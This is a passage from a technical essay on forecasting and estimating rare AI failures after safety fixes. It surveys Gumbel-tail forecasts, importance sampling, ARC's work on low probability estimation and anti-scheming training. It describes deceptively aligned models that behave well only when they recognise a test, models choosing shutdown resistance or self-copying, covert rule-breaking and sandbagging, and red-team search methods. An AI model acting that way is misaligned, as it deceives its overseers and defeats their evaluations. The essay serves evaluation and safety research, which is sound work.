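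and e^(−4.09) is about 1.7%. That is the forecast for the top 1-in-100,000 prompt. The top prompt in a million would fail about 6.5% of the time.

Averaging over the whole line gives a residual rate of about 1.3 in a million. At that rate, the assistant would make 1.3 false claims a day on average, with a 74% chance of at least one on the first day. A test with one response to each of the 1,000 prompts would almost certainly have found nothing, and the rule of three would have given an upper bound of 3,000 false claims a day. The forecast is far more specific than that bound because it assumes the line continues. About 90% of the predicted false claims come from prompts rarer than one in 1,000, which the test hardly covers.

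Small changes in the two measured points have a large effect on the result:

| Top 1-in-100 prompt | Top 1-in-1,000 prompt | Forecast for the top 1-in-100,000 prompt | False claims in one million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 | 1.7% | 1.3 |
| 1 in a million | 3 in 10,000 | 6.1% | 4.6 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 30,000 | 0.3% | 0.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.3% | 0.9 |
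| 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 | 4.9% | 3.1 |

A threefold error in the second point can move the forecast from 1.7% down to 0.3% or up to 6.1%. In the fourth row, a higher failure probability for the more common prompts lowers the forecast because it makes the rise between the two points less steep, and the forecast extends that rise.

The second point would depend heavily on chance even if every prompt were measured perfectly. The true rarity of the riskiest of 1,000 random prompts varies from sample to sample, and in 90% of samples it lies between one in 330 and one in 20,000. If the example's line were exactly right, the highest failure probability in the test could easily be anything from 0.0014% to 0.4%. Fitting ten points instead of two makes the forecast depend less on that one prompt, but all ten come from the same small sample.

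### How well the forecasts worked

Jones and colleagues first tested requests for information about making or handling 19 dangerous substances, ten chemical and nine biological. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained to be helpful without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. They removed any prompt that contained a key word from the answer. They split the rest into test sets, which they used to make forecasts, and deployment sets, which they used to check them. For worst-prompt risk, the test sets had 100 to 1,000 prompts and the deployment sets had 10,000 to 90,000. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base version of each.

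The comparison forecast, called "log-normal", fits a bell curve to all the test scores instead of a line to the top ten. Comparing the two mainly tests whether the top few scores predict the extremes better than the whole sample does. It doesn't test whether the Gumbel family is the right one, because the largest values drawn from a bell curve also follow a Gumbel distribution as the sample grows.

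| Forecast | Source of the failure probabilities | Gumbel-tail error | Log-normal error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-prompt risk, substances | Probability of one fixed sentence | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behavior frequency, substances | Probability of a key word in that sentence | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, substances | Probability of one fixed sentence | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Worst-prompt risk, substances | Sampled responses | 0.17 | Not enough data |
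| Behavior frequency, substances | Sampled responses | 0.76 | Not enough data |
| Worst-prompt risk, misaligned choices | Probability of one answer option | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Behavior frequency, misaligned choices | Probability of one answer option | 1.05 | 4.1 |

*Average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 is a factor of ten.*

For worst-prompt risk on the fixed sentences, the Gumbel-tail forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. If that figure and the average error of 1.7 cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The share within a factor of ten rose to 86% in larger tests, with 900 test prompts and 90,000 deployment prompts. With only 100 test prompts and 10,000 deployment prompts, the Gumbel-tail error was 2.15, slightly worse than the log-normal error of 2.10.

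The direction of the errors also matters, because a forecast that is too low makes the model seem safer than it is. The Gumbel-tail forecast underestimated the worst-prompt risk 34% of the time, and the log-normal forecast did so 72% of the time. The difference was greatest for behavior frequency, where a moderate error in the score of a rare prompt becomes a very large error in how often such prompts occur.

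#### Fixed text and sampled responses

Most of these tests measured the probability that the model would give one particular sentence, which takes a single pass through the model to compute. This can be far below the probability of any harmful response, which is what a developer cares about, because a model can reveal the same information in many other words. The key-word test assumed that the user had already written the start of the model's answer, up to the key word.

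The more realistic test used Claude 3.5 Haiku and 10,000 prompts for each substance. Jones and colleagues sampled 100 responses to each prompt, or 500 if very few prompts had produced the key word. They counted a response as useful if the word appeared anywhere in it, so a refusal that mentioned the word would also count. Their forecasts had an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5. Assuming that the worst deployment prompt would be no worse than the worst test prompt gave an error of 0.47. When no test prompt failed more than half the time but a deployment prompt did, the forecast correctly predicted this in 75% of such cases.

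That is the best evidence for the method on actual responses, but it concerns fairly common failures. With 100 responses per prompt, the lowest nonzero failure rate a tester can observe is 1%. Forecasts between 1% and 100% can't be off by more than a factor of 100. After a good fix, most prompts would produce no failures in such a test, so the developer couldn't fit a line.

#### Misaligned choices

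The other experiments involved ordinary applications rather than requests for dangerous information. Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. A system prompt is the set of instructions a developer gives a model before users arrive. They then used 107 multiple-choice questions to ask Claude 3.5 Sonnet about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. One question asked whether it would resist a temporary shutdown for updates. The failure probability was the chance that the model chose the misaligned option.

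The overall error was small, at 0.06, but many questions were easy to forecast because some test prompt already produced the misaligned choice more than half the time. On questions where no test prompt did, the error was 0.19, compared with 0.28 for the log-normal forecast. When Jones and colleagues combined the answers to ten questions into one score, neither method was clearly better. They also warn that a model's answers to artificial multiple-choice questions may not match what it does in open-ended tasks.

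### Replacing the fixed sentence

Angell and colleagues addressed the main weakness of the fixed-sentence tests by using importance sampling to estimate the probability of getting any response that the judge labels harmful. The method can estimate probabilities far too low to measure with 100 responses. They applied it to 7,725 rewordings of 309 harmful requests, putting 30% in a test set and 70% in a deployment set.

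They did not fit a Gumbel line. If F(τ) is the share of test prompts with a failure probability of at most τ, their forecast for n unseen prompts is

P(at least one prompt exceeds τ) = 1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

Suppose one of about 2,300 tested rewordings has a failure probability above 10%. The chance that at least one of 5,400 unseen rewordings also does is then 1 − (2,299/2,300)^5,400, or about 90%. Angell and colleagues found that such forecasts closely matched the results for the deployment set.

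This tests prediction on new wordings of the same requests, because each request had 25 rewordings and a random split almost always put some of them in each set. The deployment set was also only a little more than twice as large as the test set. The formula can't predict anything worse than the test contained. If no tested rewording exceeds τ, F(τ) is 1 and the predicted risk is zero for any n, even though, by the rule of three, up to about one prompt in 770 could still exceed it.

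Angell and colleagues suggest combining the strengths of the two methods by measuring the scores with importance sampling and extending them with a Gumbel line, but they did not test this. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) makes a similar suggestion for its own estimates, but those estimates measure how often random inputs make a chosen token the model's top choice, not the probability that a given prompt produces a failure.

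The combination would also pass on any errors in the measurements. Noise would tend to make the ten highest estimates too high, and a type of failure that importance sampling missed could make them too low.

### Where the line goes wrong

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) did the most detailed independent check in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. They studied only the forecast of the highest scores and separated its error into noise, curvature and missing groups of prompts.

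The noise remains even if the line is straight. It usually makes the forecast too high, partly because the riskiest prompt in a test tends to be rarer than its assigned position implies. The highest of 1,000 scores gets a position of one in 1,001, but its average rarity on a logarithmic scale is about one in 1,800. In the worked example, the forecasting formula gives an average forecast of about 6% for the riskiest of 100,000 prompts, while the true average is about 2.5% (averaging scores in both cases).

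*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, which studies the same forecast, calls this bias "safety-favorable". Schwarzer and Niekum point out, however, that the size of the bias varies with the test, so it isn't a reliable safety margin. They derive corrections that remove the bias on average, but the scatter in the forecasts is much larger than the bias. For a test of 44 prompts and a deployment of 891, removing the bias lowers the average squared error only from 10.4 to about 7, in units of the line's slope.

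Curvature makes the forecast too low if scores rise faster than the line as prompts become rarer, and too high if they rise more slowly. Even the bell curve has a curved tail at realistic test sizes, although it belongs to the Gumbel family.

Schwarzer and Niekum took real prompts marked as toxic from WildChat and measured the probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low, and so understated the risk, for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example with Qwen3 0.6B, a forecast from 250 prompts was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low for a deployment set of 2,050. They chose this example for its large error, but the deployment set was only about eight times the size of the test set.

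#### A group of prompts the test never included

The most serious problem in forecasting failures after a behavioral fix is a group of requests missing from the test. Suppose one coding request in 10,000 contains a particular error code, and the fixed assistant makes a false claim in 30% of its replies to such requests. All other requests follow the line in the worked example. A test of 3,000 prompts has a 74% chance of containing no request with that code. The developer would then forecast 1.3 false claims a day, but users would see about 31.

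The ten highest scores would not reveal the mistake, because they all come from the other requests. Measuring each prompt more accurately would not help either. As Schwarzer and Niekum argue, if scores on common inputs carry little information about scores on rare ones, no forecaster given only the common inputs can predict scores on the rare ones.

The forecast can also be wrong when the test includes such a request. If one of the ten points has a failure probability of 30% and the other nine lie on the example's line, the fitted line predicts that the worst prompt in a million will fail 99.8% of the time. A line fitted without that point predicts 6.5%, and the true figure is about 30%. When a single point is far above the others, it is therefore better to examine that prompt and look for related ones than to extend the line through it.

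Schwarzer and Niekum created this situation in an experiment in which a model had to keep a password secret. Specially optimized attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so most test sets of 44 prompts contained none, while most deployment sets of 891 contained at least one. They then trained the model itself to make the forecast more accurate, penalizing the gap between the forecast and the highest deployment scores. This cut the forecast's average squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. A version of the training that changed the model much less cut the error by a factor of about three on the toxic WildChat prompts.

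This remedy is another round of training, so a developer who has just finished a fix would need to test the model again afterwards. It requires a training set large enough to include the rare prompts, and Schwarzer and Niekum tested new sets only of the kinds they had trained on. A model can also learn to improve its score without becoming safer. The password score covered only the first token of the reply, but in 8,064 sampled replies from one model before this training, 170 of the 388 leaks came only after that token. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore checked longer replies and found no leaks after training.

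### Using the forecast after a fix

The method assumes that test prompts and real requests come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not study changes in this distribution, and they note that attackers may adapt their prompts to the model. Even a small change can matter, because the forecast depends on the rarest prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be almost identical by common measures of overall difference and still differ by any amount in their highest scores. In the password experiment, using tests of only the mildest kind of attack to forecast the others raised the squared error from 3.1 to 13.8.

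A fix makes the assumption harder to satisfy. If the developer tests prompts close to the ones used in retraining, the scores of the tested prompts may all have fallen sharply while other requests kept their old failure probabilities. The line would then describe the part of the traffic where the fix worked best. The developer also can't reuse the line from before the fix, because retraining may change both its height and its slope.

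The experiments forecast failures at scales at most about 1,000 times larger than the test. For a test of 3,000 prompts, that is three million requests, or three days of the coding assistant's traffic. A year's traffic is about 120,000 times the size of the test. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to larger deployments, but simulating billions of prompts to check this would be too expensive.

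Their forecast is also a single number with no uncertainty interval, which they leave to future work. A developer can roughly estimate the uncertainty by drawing many new samples of 3,000 from the tested prompts, with replacement, and fitting a line to each. Refitting with the top 20 or 50 scores is another useful check. Including more scores reduces the noise, but if the tail is curved, it also pulls the line toward the more common prompts.

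The developer can then test the forecast on a smaller scale by fitting a line to 300 of the 3,000 prompts, predicting the highest failure probability among the other 2,700, and repeating this with many random splits. If these ninefold extrapolations are inaccurate, the developer should not trust the forecast for a day of traffic, which is 333 times the size of the full test. Accurate predictions show that the line is reasonably straight within the tested range, but this check can't reveal a group of requests missing from all 3,000 prompts.

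## Estimating failures from a model's internals

Forecasts, guided searches and random tests all depend on prompts that someone has run through the model, so they can't measure a failure that occurs only on a kind of request missing from those prompts. But the computation that would produce the failure is in the model's parameters even if no test prompt triggers it. If developers could analyze that computation directly, they would not need an example of the failure.

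The main argument for estimating failures from a model's internals comes from *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024), by the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ARC studies low probability estimation, which means estimating the probability of a model output too rare to appear in a simple random sample of feasible size.

### A failure hidden behind a rare trigger

ARC describes an AI system that suggests actions for engineering projects and must never suggest one that causes large-scale harm, such as building a doomsday device. Red-teamers search for prompts that lead to harmful suggestions, and the developers train the system until it responds safely to those prompts. But the system might be deceptively aligned, meaning that it behaves well only when a situation looks like a test and does harm once it has a real opportunity.

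Even a system that recognizes tests extremely well will probably mistake one for a real project occasionally. Its chance of making a catastrophic suggestion during a test would be tiny, but still far higher than a harmless system's, because catastrophic plans are too complex to produce by accident. An inaccurate estimate of that chance could therefore still distinguish the two systems, as long as it showed that the first would deliberately cause harm under some conditions.

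A rare trigger can hide a failure even when no deception is involved. Suppose the fixed coding assistant makes a false claim only when three unusual messages appear in the same log. In the test distribution, each message appears independently in one request in 10,000, so all three appear together in one request in a trillion. At a million requests a day, that would cause about one false claim every 2,700 years. Then an update to a popular logging tool makes all three messages appear together in one request in 1,000, and the assistant makes 1,000 false claims a day. In the transfer rule, w would be a billion, so even a very low bound from the test would not usefully limit the new rate.

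The one-in-a-trillion estimate would still have been valuable before the update, as evidence that the model contained the behavior. Simple sampling would need about 10¹⁴ prompts to measure that probability with a relative error of 10%. But if the developer knew from the model's internals that the false claim requires all three messages, a million prompts would include each message about 100 times. Multiplying the three frequencies would then give the probability with a relative error of about 17%. ARC gives a more extreme example, in which an action is catastrophic only if 20 features of the model are active at once. If each is active 1% of the time and they are independent, the probability that all 20 are active is 10⁻⁴⁰.

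### Searching for inputs that produce a rare token

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested several methods on a problem small enough to check their estimates. They used three language models, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of input, including random English words, fragments of Python code, and capital letters after the words "He screamed:". Each input was 21 to 34 tokens long, and each token was drawn independently from a specified distribution.

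A failure meant that the model's most probable next token was one particular target token. The models ran at temperature zero, so each input either always produced the target or never did. Every failure was therefore concentrated, in the sense used earlier.

To find the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs of each kind. They chose up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could use about 65,000 runs of the model. A simple random sample of that size would contain a one-in-10-million event about 0.7% of the time.

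Two of the methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs that are more likely to produce the target and then reweights them. Both use the model's gradients, which show how small changes to the input would affect the target's logit, the score the model gives it as a possible next token. At temperature zero, the model outputs the token with the highest logit.

Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling changes the token probabilities at each position separately. If token x has probability pᵢ(x) at position i, the method makes its new probability proportional to

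pᵢ(x) × e^(sᵢ(x)/T),

where sᵢ(x) is an estimate of how much that token raises the target's logit on average, and a smaller T favors helpful tokens more strongly. The method draws 256 inputs, updates the estimates of sᵢ(x), and repeats this 256 times. Because it treats positions separately, it can miss effects that depend on a combination of tokens. It would struggle, for example, if the target's logit were high only when the last two tokens matched.

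Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling handles such combinations by scoring the whole input. It uses a Markov chain like the one Dorman and colleagues used, with the target's logit as the score, but it changes the prompt instead of the response. At each step, it picks a random position in the prompt and uses the gradient there to choose a replacement token that is likely to raise the target's logit.

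Wu and Hilton adapted this way of choosing tokens from an attack that finds prompts that make a model break its rules. They point out that any red-teaming method can become an importance sampling method if the tester can calculate the weights.

#### Where the search fails

Both methods still have to find inputs that produce the target. If they find none, their estimate is zero, as it would be from a simple sample with no failures. They therefore work poorly for triggers that give no sign when an input is close. Wu and Hilton illustrate this with a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit code. Finding an input that gives a chosen code is infeasible, but the codes behave like random numbers, so anyone who understands the function can estimate the probability of a particular code as 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻⁷⁷.

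### Recombining activations

Quadratic Logit Decomposition doesn't need an input that produces the target. It uses the model's final activation, the list of 512 numbers from which these models calculate their logits. The tester records this activation for n random inputs and splits each one into a component along a single direction, a, and the remainder, b. The direction is chosen to point toward the nearest activation that would produce the target. The method then combines every a with every b to make n² virtual activations and calculates the share that would produce the target.

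As an example with four prompts, suppose the parts a and b are each a single number, and the model produces the target when a + b is more than 10.

| Prompt | a | b | a + b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

None of the prompts produces the target, so simple sampling gives an estimate of zero. Of the 16 possible pairs, only the a from prompt 3 with the b from prompt 1 exceeds 10. The method's estimate is therefore 1/16, although the tester still has no prompt that produces the target.

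With 65,536 inputs, the method has 4.3 billion pairs, the same as the number of inputs Wu and Hilton used to find the true probabilities. It sorts the values of a to count the successful pairs without checking each one. But the pairs are less informative than 4.3 billion separate inputs, because they reuse the same parts.

The saving also depends on how evenly the two parts contribute to the target. Wu and Hilton calculate it for parts that each follow a bell curve. If both contribute equally, estimating a probability p takes about 1/√p activations, or about 32,000 for a one-in-a-billion event. If b contributes twice as much as a, estimating the same probability takes about 100,000. If only a contributes, recombining saves nothing and the estimate takes a billion.

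#### When the parts are not independent

Recombining assumes that a and b are independent across prompts. The method rescales the activations so that the two parts are uncorrelated, but uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other.

Suppose unusual formatting in one prompt in 1,000 makes both parts large in magnitude, and each is positive or negative at random. The target appears only when both are large and positive, which happens on one prompt in 4,000. The parts are uncorrelated because their signs are unrelated. Each is large and positive on one prompt in 2,000, so recombining them gives an estimate of 1/2,000 × 1/2,000, or one in four million, which is 1,000 times too low.

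The method can also overestimate the probability. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 makes only *a* large and a different one in 1,000 makes only *b* large, again with random signs. The two parts are never large together, so the true probability is zero, but the estimate is still one in four million. More samples don't fix either error. When Wu and Hilton gave the method many more samples, its accuracy improved at first, then leveled off below that of the importance sampling methods.

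### How the methods compared

For a true probability p and an estimate p̂, Wu and Hilton scored each method with the Itakura–Saito loss,

p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1.

This loss depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so a tenfold error in the same direction gives the same loss at one in a billion as at one in 100,000. It penalizes low estimates more than high ones. The loss is 1.4 for an estimate ten times too high and 6.7 for one ten times too low.

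| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian Logit Difference | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

*Average Itakura–Saito loss over the eight kinds of input; lower is better.*

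The best constant guess stands in for simple sampling, which would nearly always return zero. Gaussian Logit Difference, a simple baseline, fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit. It hardly improved on the constant guess. Quadratic Logit Decomposition did better, but both importance sampling methods beat it on average at every model size.

The best average score, 1.37, is about the same as the score for an estimate that is always ten times too high, so even the best method was imprecise. Scores also varied with the kind of input. On the four-layer model, the Markov chain method scored 0.55 on one kind and 2.30 on another.

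The advantage of the method that uses activations over the constant guess shrank as models grew, from 0.80 with one layer to 0.46 with four, while the Markov chain's rose from 0.94 to 1.15. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* adds that more advanced sampling methods might have done better than the two tested. The researchers didn't build those because they were more interested in methods that don't need to find failing inputs.

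That interest is partly in training, where a developer can try to make a failure rarer by lowering its estimated probability. With importance sampling, this amounts to finding failing prompts and training on them, which developers already do. Training against an estimate based on activations could in principle reduce failures that nobody has found. The developer would then need a different method to check the result, because training might have lowered the estimate by exploiting its errors, such as a false assumption of independence, without making the failure rarer.

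### Scoring the methods without correcting their answers

The Itakura–Saito loss is infinite when the estimate is zero, and the importance sampling methods often returned zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates by fitting a curve to the true probabilities before scoring them. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu point out that a developer couldn't make this adjustment in practice, because it requires the true probabilities, which the developer is trying to find.

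They propose a loss that stays finite at zero, so that they can score the estimates as they are:

p^(α−2) × ∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = p to t = p̂.

The integral adds up a penalty for moving from the true probability to the estimate, with larger penalties at lower probabilities. The small constant ε keeps the total finite when p̂ is zero. The factor in front keeps the penalty for a given relative error roughly the same for rare and very rare events. The user chooses α according to how much worse it is to underestimate a risk than to overestimate it. An α of 1.5 penalizes both errors about equally. When α is 2 and ε is zero, the formula is the Itakura–Saito loss.

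For audits of catastrophic risk, Parulekar and Liu suggest setting α between 3 and 6. At α = 4, the penalty for a tenfold underestimate is about 1,750 times the penalty for a tenfold overestimate. Calling a one-in-a-billion event certain brings no larger a penalty than an estimate that is 1.5 times too low. A method could therefore score well by exaggerating every risk, but its estimates would not help a developer choose between two fixes.

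#### Subset simulation on activations

Parulekar and Liu also propose Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting, a form of subset simulation that changes the model's final activations instead of its prompts. The score is the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit. Each step starts with 2,000 activations and keeps the 40% with the smallest gap. The method then produces the next set through small changes, which follow a distribution that the tester has fitted to the activations for 65,536 random inputs.

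Reaching a one-in-a-billion event takes about 23 steps. Activations are easier to search than prompts because they can change by tiny amounts, while a token can only be swapped for another token.

The new estimator and the new scoring gave a very different ranking on the same models and kinds of input:

| Method | One layer, α = 1.5 | Two layers, α = 1.5 | Four layers, α = 1.5 | Four layers, α = 2 |
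|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling | 456 | 453 | 380 | 279,000 |
| Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling | 225 | 443 | 707 | 538,000 |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | 67 | 54 | 47 | 857 |
| Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting | 17 | 51 | 28 | 4,547 |

*Average loss; lower is better. Scores with different values of α are not comparable.*

The importance sampling methods now rank last because nothing corrects their estimates of zero. Quadratic Logit Decomposition tends to overestimate very rare events, which helps it rank first when underestimates are penalized more than overestimates. Parulekar and Liu had also fixed a bug in the method's original code, which improved its results.

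None of the methods was precise. The new estimator's score of 28 is equivalent to being off by a factor of about 250 on every token, although large misses count heavily in that average. The true probabilities were uncertain too, because a one-in-a-billion event appears only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, which gives a relative error of about 48%. After Parulekar and Liu removed tokens with fewer than 20 appearances, the new estimator no longer beat Quadratic Logit Decomposition at every model size. Its advantage was mainly on the rarest tokens, and it took 300 to 400 times as long to run.

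The method's accuracy depends on the shape of the fitted distribution. Parulekar and Liu tested this on 12 target tokens for inputs made of hexadecimal characters. With a bell curve, 11 of the 12 estimates were at least 1,000 times too low. With the heavier-tailed distribution they normally used, 1 of the 12 was that low. The search may also reach activations that no text could produce, and would count them as failures. A developer can't rule this out without finding a real prompt that produces the target.

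### Competing with sampling at equal cost

ARC has since set a more specific goal. In the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, it proposes the matching sampling principle. For any neural network, the principle holds, there is an explanation of the network's structure, no longer than the network itself up to a constant factor, that allows an algorithm to estimate the network's average output at least as well as random sampling at the same cost. If sampling would use n runs of the network, the algorithm may take about as long as those runs, and its squared error must be at most

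(variance of the output)/n.

The algorithm must also be "mechanistic", meaning it works out the answer from the network's structure instead of generalizing from examples. ARC has no formal definition of the term but illustrates it with a network whose known structure suggests an average output of zero. If 100 test inputs all give an output of 1, a sampler would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic algorithm would use the output of 1 for those 100 inputs but still estimate an average of zero for the rest, until someone found a structural reason for the pattern.

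A trivial explanation could just state the average. To prevent this, ARC requires that the same explanation can be used to answer many randomly chosen questions about the network. Another version of the principle requires that finding the explanation take no more time than training the network, up to a constant factor. If finding it took exactly as long as training, producing a model would take twice as long.

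Matching sampling would not by itself help with rare failures. A failure with probability p has variance close to p, so the allowed squared error is about p/n. An estimate of zero has a squared error of p², which is within that limit whenever p is below about 1/n. Given the compute for a 3,000-prompt test, an algorithm could therefore estimate zero for a one-in-a-million failure and still satisfy the principle. ARC expects that an algorithm able to match sampling on every network would do much better than sampling on trained networks, because training gives them a lot of structure. ARC's work on rare failures depends on this conjecture.

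#### Results on random networks

The clearest success so far is on untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) covers multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of neural network, with random parameters and inputs drawn from a bell curve. The method describes the values at each layer by their averages, their spread and their main departures from a bell curve, then calculates how the next layer would change these, without ever running the network on an input.

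The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the best algorithms beat sampling on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. In some cases, they matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the computation. However, they often took longer to run because the researchers had not optimized them for real hardware.

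The advantage was greater for rare events. With about as much computation as N samples, the algorithm sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times lower than 1/N with a relative error below 30%. At that rate, it would use about as much computation as a 3,000-prompt test to estimate a probability of about one in 300,000. A simple sample of 3,000 prompts would have only a 1% chance of containing such an event.

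The method works because random parameters keep the values at each layer close to a bell curve. Training can make more complicated patterns important, and the current algorithm does not track them. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) compares its result to the first step of a proof by induction. The next step would be an algorithm that updates its description of the network as training proceeds, after each training step, which ARC expects to be much harder. Other recent work on ARC's site extends the approach to more random problems, and ARC has launched a public contest to improve its estimates for random networks.

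### Can the hard cases be solved?

For some networks, there may be no efficient method to estimate the failure rate accurately. Suppose a model behaves badly only when its input solves a logic puzzle made of many clauses, each of which can be satisfied in three ways. Computer scientists widely believe that no efficient algorithm can count the solutions to every such puzzle, even approximately. Estimating how often such models fail on random inputs would be just as hard.

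ARC accepts this but argues that a reasonable estimate is still possible. A random input satisfies each clause with probability 7/8, so if the clauses are independent, it satisfies all C of them with probability (7/8)^C. For 100 clauses, that is about 1.6 in a million. In one example with three clauses, the independence estimate is 67% and the true figure is 62.5%. For puzzles chosen at random, the formula is exactly right on average.

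An estimate that is right on average may not be enough for a developer who has one model to release. ARC considers a function that is equally likely to fail on none of its N possible inputs or on exactly one, when nobody can tell which. The sensible estimate of its failure rate is 1/(2N), but the true rate is either zero or 1/N. That difference matters if the failing input becomes common in deployment, because the function would then fail often rather than never.

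A trained model also isn't a random puzzle, so training could have produced a trigger with many more solutions than the formula predicts. ARC replies that the training process must then have contained the information that made the trigger more likely, so an explanation built up during training could use the same information. ARC claims only that the estimates could be good enough to detect a model that deliberately causes harm, not that they would always be accurate, and no experiment has yet shown that they could be good enough.

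ARC also found faults in its own approach of describing the model one layer at a time. Suppose one layer calculates a complicated yes-or-no property of the input, and a later layer calculates it again and checks that the two answers agree. The answers always agree, but a method that can't follow the calculation treats them as independent coin tosses and estimates that they agree half the time. If the model failed only when the answers differed, this method would estimate a 50% failure rate for a model that never fails. ARC concludes that an adequate method must consider all the layers together.

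David Matolcsi, who worked on the 2024 research, describes problems with this work in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) responds that much of what ARC now considers central is newer than that account. The matching sampling principle gives the work a clearer target, but the 2026 results on random networks don't answer the objection about computational hardness. ARC's executive director calls the agenda "an ambitious bet" in *Returning to ARC*.

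#### Defining a catastrophe

An estimate also needs a precise definition of failure. ARC proposes using a weaker but trusted AI model as the judge. The judge could have extra time, query the stronger model about its plan, run experiments, and flag anything it can't interpret. If the judge had even a small chance of catching each harmful action, the estimate would be too low but could still distinguish a deceptive model from a harmless one. If the stronger model could identify harmful actions that the judge could never catch, the estimate would miss them completely.

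False alarms can also hide a failure this rare. In an ordinary test, the coding assistant's developer can remove them by reading every flagged response, but these methods may not produce any responses to read. ARC hopes to distinguish actions that look harmless because they are harmless from actions that the model chose because they look harmless. It has given this problem lower priority than estimation, which it considers more likely to remain unsolved.

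The developer must also choose a distribution of inputs that includes the trigger. Wu and Hilton suggest one that gives some probability to every input the model might receive in use. Completely random text would meet this condition, but most of the failures it revealed might be ones no user would ever cause. A deceptive model might also fail only on an input that testers can't produce, such as the solution to a code that it predicts someone will break. ARC says that detecting this would require understanding future inputs as well as the model does.

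### The distance to a deployed model

These methods are far from ready to measure the coding assistant's residual rate. The largest trained model in either set of experiments had four layers, and Parulekar and Liu say that nobody has tested whether their results hold at the scale of modern models. The inputs were random tokens instead of real requests. The failures were single tokens at temperature zero, which a developer could block with a simple filter, but a false claim about running code takes many tokens, and each one affects the next.

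Wu and Hilton suggest a way to turn a complicated failure into a single token. To measure how often a model writes buggy code, for example, a tester could give the code to GPT-4, ask whether it contains bugs, and estimate how often the answer ends in "YES". The method would then have to analyze both models together, including every token the first one writes. It would also count GPT-4's mistakes as failures.

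A smaller experiment is already possible, because Quadratic Logit Decomposition doesn't require independent input tokens. The developer could take 3,000 real sessions in which the assistant had not run the code, add the question "Did you run this code?", and estimate how often the most probable first token of the answer would be "Yes". The 3,000 activations would give nine million pairs. If none of the 3,000 answers began with "Yes" but the estimate was well above zero, the developer would have reason to search for prompts that cause the false claim. An estimate of zero would be much weaker evidence, because a trigger missing from all 3,000 sessions might produce activations unlike any combination of the recorded parts.

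## Judging published fixes and choosing the next test

Developers still judge a fix mostly by counting failures in a test, because no method can yet determine a deployed model's failure rate from its internals. A published result may support up to three claims: the fix lowered the failure rate, the rate on these tests is below a stated number, and the rate in deployment is below that number. Published results often provide strong evidence for the first claim but usually provide weak or no evidence for the third.

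### Training against covert actions

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Apollo Research and OpenAI tried to reduce covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. They trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about written rules against such actions before acting. They then ran 26 evaluations that differed from the training data and contained more than 180 simulated tasks. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

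A thirty-fold drop across so many environments is good evidence that the rate fell. Putting an upper bound on the remaining rate is harder, because the headline rates come without the total numbers of failures and runs needed to calculate an interval.

The number of environments may also matter more than the number of runs. The 0.4% of runs in which o3 still acts covertly could be spread evenly across environments, or they could all come from one of 180 equally tested environments, where o3 acts covertly in 72% of runs. In the second case, the environments are the independent units, and finding one bad environment in 180 gives a 95% upper bound of 2.6% on the share of bad environments. The overall rate in environments like these could then be as high as 2.6% × 72%, or 1.9%. Running the same 180 environments more often would not lower the upper bound on the share of bad environments.

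These figures don't measure how often the models act covertly in deployment. The researchers built the environments to reveal covert actions, so the rate on ordinary requests could be far lower. It could also be higher than the tests suggest, because the models acted covertly less often when they recognized a test. The researchers can't rule out that this recognition caused part of the drop. They found further misbehavior when they red-teamed the trained models.

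### Fixes found by automated researchers

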